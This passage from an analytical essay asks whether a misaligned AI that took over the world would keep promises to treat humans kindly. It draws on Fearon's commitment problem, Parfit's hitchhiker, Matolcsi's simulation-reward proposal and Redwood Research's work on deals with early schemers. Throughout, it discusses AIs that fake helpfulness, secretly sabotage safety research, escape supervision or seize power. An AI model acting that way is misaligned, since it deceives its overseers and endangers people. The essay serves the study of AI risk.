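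Concern for humans alone would give AIs little reason to negotiate. With the figures above, each AI could gain about 11% on a rival by racing while the rival paused, and would lose only a millionth of what it values if people died. But AIs have much stronger reasons to avoid a race, because it wastes resources they all want. Once they were dividing up the solar system for those reasons, sparing the Earth would again take something like a billionth of the total, and a single AI that cared enough could give the others resources in exchange for leaving the Earth alone. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before competition led them to boil the oceans.

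An agreement also has to be enforced. Lo and Zhao analyse a related problem, in which humans penalise AI systems that seem selfish but sometimes misjudge them. If helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, escaping supervision reduces it by 20%, and one judgement in ten is wrong, then honest systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. With a weaker penalty, openly selfish systems grow faster than honest ones. Systems that fake help grow faster when the penalty is stronger, because honest systems are still sometimes punished by mistake.

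If AIs policed each other in the same way, a concern that required little sacrifice would be much easier to enforce. When the burden of helping is a millionth and the other numbers stay the same, any penalty above about 1.25 millionths is enough, and no penalty is too strong. The agreement would fail if faking compliance became even less of a burden than complying. That is hard to imagine for an agreement to leave the Earth alone, since other AIs could check by looking at the Earth.

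Merging goals has a drawback too, since it can dilute concern for humans. If a thousand equally powerful AIs combined their values, and only one of them gave humans a weight of one in a million, the combined weight would be one in a billion, about the share of resources needed to spare people. The commenter who mentioned "small vestigial values" suggested that coordination might therefore leave less kindness in the world than competition would, since some separate agents would probably still have such values.

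### Waiting until it is safe to be kind

Greenblatt's main answer to Tyre was that AIs could compete first and act on their kindness later. An AI that mostly wants long-run power can do whatever a purely power-seeking AI would do, including protecting its short-term survival, so a small concern for humans would not put it at a disadvantage. Researchers call this *strategy stealing*, because an agent can copy the strategy of its most ruthless rival whatever its own values are.

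Tyre had allowed for this in his original argument, and later added that an AI can survive either because it happens to want things that help it compete, or because it is patient and rational enough to compete regardless of what it wants. He tentatively expects the first AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people are, so selection would act mostly on their values. Later AIs would be more patient, and selection would act more on how well they plan, so less kindness would be lost if patient AIs appeared sooner.

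In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values have disadvantages that patience can't remove. He was worried about "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. An AI with these values can put everything into growth, whereas a kind AI must eventually devote some resources to kindness. A kind AI can do that safely if defence is easy, but if attack is easy, it may never be safe. One commenter estimated that taking no precautions against locust-like rivals would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, and thought serious precautions would be needed if defenders in space lacked a strong enough advantage over attackers.

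Greenblatt accepted a similar view, expecting that if evolutionary pressure continued forever, every system would eventually act much as if it cared only about long-run power. If competition never let an AI act on its concern for humans, that concern would not help them, so an AI's willingness to wait helps only if the competition ends.

Even if the competition ended, it would probably end too late for the people now alive. An AI that wants happy minds to exist can wait a million years to build them, but an AI that wants living people to survive must keep the Earth habitable throughout the race. A patient AI might instead scan people's brains during the race and revive them afterwards, which would take far fewer resources than protecting the Earth. Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection.

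## What a promise of kind treatment after takeover is worth

Suppose an AI that is close to taking control of the world promises to treat people well afterwards and asks them not to resist. How much they should rely on this depends on whether the AI means it, whether it will still want to keep the promise later, and whether any successor that takes power will accept being bound by a promise it didn't make.

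Even if an AI passed a perfect lie detector test while promising to treat people kindly, people would learn only what it intends now. They would not know what it will want after it has examined its values or rebuilt its mind, and the AI might not know either. Most couples sincerely intend to stay together when they marry, but many divorce. An honest and careful AI would probably volunteer that it intends to look after people but cannot vouch for every system that comes after it.

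### Promises without a sheriff

Governments often make promises that nobody can enforce, so political scientists have studied what such promises are worth. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight, since both sides would do better to agree on a settlement beforehand and avoid the losses of war. Part of his answer is the *commitment problem*. If one side will later be free to break its promise, and may want to, the other side can't rely on it, so the two may fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war.

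Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both would gain from a binding promise to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither has reason to believe the other. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce promises by retaliating against anyone who breaks one. That doesn't work for the gunslingers, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate. Nor could people retaliate against an AI that had taken all their power.

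His analysis of preventive war is closer to the case of an AI whose power is growing. In a simplified version of his model, two states divide something worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight this year, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything from then on. If they fight next year, the rising state is certain to win.

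If the declining state fights now, it can expect 5, minus its losses from the war. If it waits, the rising state can credibly offer it at most all of this year's share, worth 1, because from next year nothing would stop the rising state from taking everything. The declining state does better by fighting unless its losses from the war would exceed 4. Both states would prefer an even split every year to a war, since each would get 5 without any losses, but the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep to the split.

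The states in this example are honest, understand each other perfectly and never change their motives, so the distrust comes entirely from their situation. Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. He thinks something similar may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more.

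In the full model, the stronger state still leaves the weaker state about as much as the weaker one could get by fighting, so that it won't fight. After a takeover, people could get nothing by fighting, so an AI that reasoned only in this way would leave them nothing.

But Fearon's states want as much of the prize as they can get, whereas an AI with partial concern also wants people to be all right. If that concern outweighs what its other aims lose when it spares people, the AI isn't tempted to break its promise, but it would have spared them without one. The promise makes a difference only if the concern has faded or changed, and then the AI is in the same position as Fearon's rising state.

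An AI's successors would have even less reason to keep its promise. A new government usually pays its predecessor's debts, largely because it will want to borrow again. People under an AI would have nothing to lend, so a successor would need some other reason to honour a promise it never made. A promise adds protection beyond the AI's concern for humans only if something other than that concern makes the AI and its successors keep it.

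### Being the kind of agent that pays

The AI might keep its word. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car has broken down in the desert at night. A stranger stops, and the man, who cannot pay on the spot, promises a large reward for a ride home. The man cares only about himself and cannot lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home he will gain nothing by paying, so he won't. The stranger sees this in his face and drives off. If the man had been someone who kept promises even when it no longer benefited him, he would have got home.

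Philosophers now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. It shows that a selfish agent can gain by having a settled disposition to keep its word, but only if the other side can read its intentions. Suppose the rescue is worth V to the man and the reward would cost him R. The driver judges correctly with probability a whether a traveller would pay, and takes only those who he thinks would. A man who would pay can expect a(V − R), and one who wouldn't can expect (1 − a)V. It is better to be someone who pays when

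a > V/(2V − R).

If the reward costs 1% of what the rescue is worth, a has to be above about 50.3%, so the driver only needs to be slightly better than a coin toss.

An AI that wants people's cooperation during a takeover could promise to treat them kindly afterwards. If their trust would raise its chance of success by even one percentage point, that gain would be about ten million times larger than what it would give up by keeping the promise, since Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would use a billionth of its resources. If people could read the AI's intentions a little better than chance, it would then do better to become a sincere promise-keeper than to fake it. This is a surprisingly good argument for trusting the promise.

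It has several weaknesses, though. An AI that could take over without anyone's trust gains nothing by being trustworthy. People might also judge an AI's intentions worse than chance, since one practiced at sounding sincere could be more convincing when lying than a clumsy honest one telling the truth. Nobody can yet check by reading an AI's goals directly from its parameters. The driver also has an easier job, because he has to predict what the same man will do in a few hours, while people would have to predict what an AI and its successors would do over centuries.

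People also disagree about what a rational person should do after getting home. On one view, he should do whatever has the best consequences from then on, which means not paying. Under *updateless decision theory*, he should follow the policy he would have chosen before he knew how things would turn out, which means paying. In a discussion under a post by the LessWrong writer David Matolcsi about how an AI might be induced to spare people, one participant argued that once he was at the cash machine, he would be better off not paying, even though his earlier self was better off if the driver expected him to pay. Another said that if his future self followed updateless theory, it would be because he thought it right at the time, not because his earlier self had committed him to it. An AI that reasoned like either of them could make a sincere promise and later decide that it had no reason to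 keep it.

A disposition to keep promises would probably survive the AI's reflection on its values better than a faint concern for humans. The concern makes an exception for one species, so an AI that dislikes arbitrary exceptions has more reason to remove it. Keeping promises is also useful among AIs that deal with each other, and an AI that broke its word to helpless people might look like a riskier partner to the others. If the AI gave its promises a weight of only one in ten thousand, they would count a hundred times as much as a concern with a weight of one in a million.

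A disposition to keep promises would do less about successors, because a successor could keep its own promises and still ignore its predecessor's. The AI could promise to build only successors that would honour its word, but it would have to be able to build them. The disposition also wouldn't settle what a promise means. In the earlier example, the AI that housed everyone separately would think it had kept a promise of kind treatment. A promise never to touch the Earth's land, seas or sunlight would be harder to reinterpret, but it would also cover less.

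### Giving up the power to break the promise

If an AI doubts that it will want to keep its promise later, it can try to make the promise impossible to break. Fearon points out that a rising state can have a reason to give away some of its new strength, so that its neighbours won't attack while they still can. In classical European diplomacy, the other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them gain too. An AI could similarly leave people in control of something it needed, such as part of its power supply.

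That would make the promise far more believable, but it would also mean the AI had not taken effectively all power. After a full takeover, any machinery that enforced the promise would belong to the AI, whether it was a rule in the AI's own code or the simple program in charge of the Earth mentioned earlier.

Matolcsi wants an AI to bind itself for at least a billion years. For that commitment to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, its risk of failure would have to be about one in ten billion per year. Exact digital copying might prevent accidental errors, but it would not stop more capable successors that wanted to remove the commitment. Matolcsi acknowledges in a footnote that an AI making a lasting change to its own goals would basically have to solve the alignment problem.

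A rule also needs someone to interpret it. Matolcsi's rule would let the AI intervene in human affairs only as far as necessary to stop humanity from wiping itself out with some new technology. One cautious AI might think this allowed it to ban a single dangerous technology, and another might think it had to ban most of science. The AI would also need a motive to build the machinery. If its only motive is a weak concern for humans, it won't sacrifice much to build it. Matolcsi's proposal is meant to give it a stronger motive.

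### Payment from somewhere else

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) suggests that people who survive the arrival of superintelligence should reward AIs that spare humans elsewhere. A human civilisation that solved alignment and spread across much of the universe could run many realistic simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If an AI took over one of these simulated worlds, left the humans alone and bound itself never to harm them, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, the most it could expect would be a server to run on.

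An AI that takes over the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it thinks there is a chance q that it is. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and gives up one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. Sparing them is the better choice when 10q > 1 − q, which means q only has to be more than about 9%. An AI that wants nothing but paperclips would reason the same way, because it can use planets to make paperclips.

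This way of holding an AI to its promise depends less on the AI's values than the other two do. The reward appeals to whatever the AI wants most, so it would still matter to an AI that had lost its concern for humans, or to a successor that never had any. Those giving the reward would also be an external check, because they decide what counts as kind treatment. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed during the takeover. He would give two planets if only a small human population survived in permanent freedom, and at most two if people survived only as digital copies.

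However, the reward is also a promise, and the people making it might later decide not to keep it. Matolcsi wants to bind himself now because after surviving for a million years, he might no longer think it worthwhile to give up ten planets to save one. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his adult wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult would probably keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys, and that he was asking for a similarly small share. Another commenter thought that an AI unsure whether the simulators would keep their promise might put the chance at one half and still accept. The expected reward then falls to five planets, and q has to be above about 17%.

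Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to do this. If humanity's success depended on 75 independent quantum events all going the right way, each with even odds, successful versions of our world would make up only about one part in 4 × 10²², and all their resources together would hardly be enough to trade for a single star for the others. Matolcsi replied that the chance of success need not be measured from today. Civilisations whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago could be much more likely to succeed and still be similar enough to us to run the simulations.

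One commenter imagined that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations of young AIs, with no penalty for ruthless behaviour, so that its earlier self would be less confident that humans were watching. If AIs usually succeed in taking over, they would have far more resources for this than the human simulators. An AI might consider so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it would ignore them all. Or it might dismiss the possibility that it is in a simulation and take the planet.

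Sparing people could also mean giving up more than a planet. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay in expanding into space puts about three galaxies out of reach, roughly one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If the AI were racing expanding aliens, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million. He would have the simulators give more than that to any AI that cared about the loss, and thinks they would have enough to do so.

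Over time, the AI would become more confident that it was not in a simulation, because simulating its growing civilisation would take more and more resources. Matolcsi therefore insists that the AI must bind itself before it becomes much smarter. The reward gives the AI a reason to build binding machinery, but that machinery then has to keep the AI to its promise, despite the difficulties about successors and interpretation.

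Other kinds of outside reward might last longer. If the AI expects to meet aliens who would give it something in return for living humans, it and its successors have a reason to keep humans alive until that meeting. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that even if very few such beings cared, what they offered could be enough. One reader disagreed, putting about 1% on trade with luckier human civilisations and 5–10% on aliens. The reader thought kind aliens would not be enough, because they would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for losing them.

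Christiano took bargaining seriously in 2023, and thought such considerations mattered more than an AI's own kindness, as far as the two can be separated. None of this would reassure people in advance, since they couldn't check whether the aliens or the simulators existed.

### Deals while both sides can still withhold something

People could get more reliable terms from an AI before a takeover, while they can still check what it does and withhold what they offered in return. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris proposed deals of this kind in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). They have in mind a misaligned AI that would like power but has less than about a 1% chance of getting a significant share of it. It might secretly sabotage safety research while waiting for an opportunity.

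Developers would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation whose trustees would further the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show the developers how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging their work, and tell them about security holes. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

A weaker misaligned AI might accept a deal with humans because it has no better option. It could instead help a more capable AI take over later and hope that this AI will share its goals or reward its help. Stastny and colleagues consider both unlikely. Training could give the two AIs quite different goals, and they would have no chance to agree on terms. The weaker AI could also try to align its successor with itself, but it would have to work in secret, and its developers failed at the same task even though they could work openly.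 People who receive a promise from a more powerful AI have the same reasons to distrust it.

In these deals humans are the ones who might break their word, because the AI will be obsolete by the time they owe it payment. They also control most of what it sees and could invent an offer. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies adopt an honesty policy setting out when they intend to be truthful to AIs, so that they can make promises the AIs will believe. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests doing this early, so that later models can find a long public record of the policy, though a model could still suspect that a company had faked the record.

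A commenter on Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* worried about promises to look after old models in the distant future, since no company can guarantee that it will have the resources or the power by then. An AI that promises kind treatment on behalf of successors it hasn't built can't guarantee that it will be able to keep its promise either, even if it is sincere.

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed that the law should let AIs own property and enforce contracts. AIs would then have something to lose in a conflict, and humans would find it harder to cheat them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers full legal personhood unlikely while political will is low. It suggests focusing on deals that both sides can complete and check soon, instead of trying to make long-term promises believable.

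The same post sorts what people might buy from an AI by how soon they can check it. An AI can hand over evidence of its own misalignment immediately. People can usually verify a promise not to take over only in retrospect, and the post recommends discounting such goods according to how much they can trust the AI. A promise to be kind after a takeover is worth even less, because by the time people learn whether the AI kept it, they can no longer withhold payment. If an AI offered such a promise, people would do better to ask for something they could check immediately, such as help in finding its hidden goals.

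### Multiplying the chances

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the uncertainties add up. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the AI's promise is sincere, a 0.7 chance that its concern for humans survives reflection, a 0.7 chance that the concern passes to its successors, and a 0.8 chance that it keeps a meaning people would recognise. The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.35.

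None of the four is unlikely, but they probably don't all hold. A perfect lie detector would raise the probability that they do to only about 39%. Certainty that the concern would survive reflection would raise it to about 50%, as would certainty that the concern would pass to successors. Competition with other AIs, which the example leaves out, would lower the probability further.

Multiplying is correct if each number is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. People who estimate the chances one at a time usually leave that out, and the four could well be correlated. An AI that takes more care to preserve its values would probably do better at both reflection and handover. Suppose half of possible AIs are careful and have a 0.95 chance of success at each of the last three steps. The other half have a 0.45 chance at reflection, 0.45 at handover and 0.65 at keeping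 the meaning. The averages are still 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, but the chance that everything holds rises to about 45%.

The chances could also be negatively correlated. To make its concern easier to pass on, an AI might simplify it to "keep humans alive", which would make the concern more likely to survive handover but make people less likely to recognise the result as kindness. If we know only the four separate chances, the chance that all four steps succeed could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The upper limit is the smallest of the four chances. The lower limit applies if no two failures ever occur together, because the chances of failure, 10%, 30%, 30% and 20%, then add up to 90%.

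Outside rewards would give people another way to survive. If there were a 30% chance that such rewards would make the AI spare people even when its own concern had failed, the total chance of survival would rise from 35% to about 55%. That figure would include worlds in which the AI kept people alive only for the reward and gave them no more than the reward required.

### A better outlook after a disaster

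These numbers can be read optimistically. If an AI has already taken over, a 35% chance of kind treatment is far better than none, and anything that raises that chance is worth doing beforehand. Matolcsi wrote his post partly so that AIs might read it and take the possibility of a reward more seriously. He thinks his argument is a strong case against claims that an AI takeover would have more than an 80% chance of killing literally everyone. Critics who dismiss every chance of kindness may also persuade people that nothing they do now could improve the outcome after a takeover, and the arguments don't justify that conclusion.

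But people who think kindness is possible don't generally conclude that a takeover would be acceptable. Matolcsi says building an AI that escapes human control would still be a very bad idea. An AI that accepted his whole argument might still use weapons of mass destruction if they made it more likely to win, because losing planets for killing people would matter much less to it than gaining the universe. He also thinks it could be a huge tragedy if humanity kept the Earth but lost everything else it might have done in the universe.

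In the same notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects that survivors would be permanently disempowered and that the future would probably be much less good. He doesn't think most people should act differently depending on whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. Either would be an enormous disaster, and preventing it would be worth about the same effort.

People would also have no way to claim what they had a 35% chance of getting. If the AI broke its promise after fifty years, they could not take back their consent. They would have had no earlier takeover to show them how such promises turn out. The AI's offer would also be weak evidence of its sincerity, since an insincere AI would have at least as much reason to make the offer before a takeover, when it could still persuade people not to resist. Matolcsi would rather humanity put off building such systems for a very long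 time, until a wiser and better-coordinated generation could decide whether to try.
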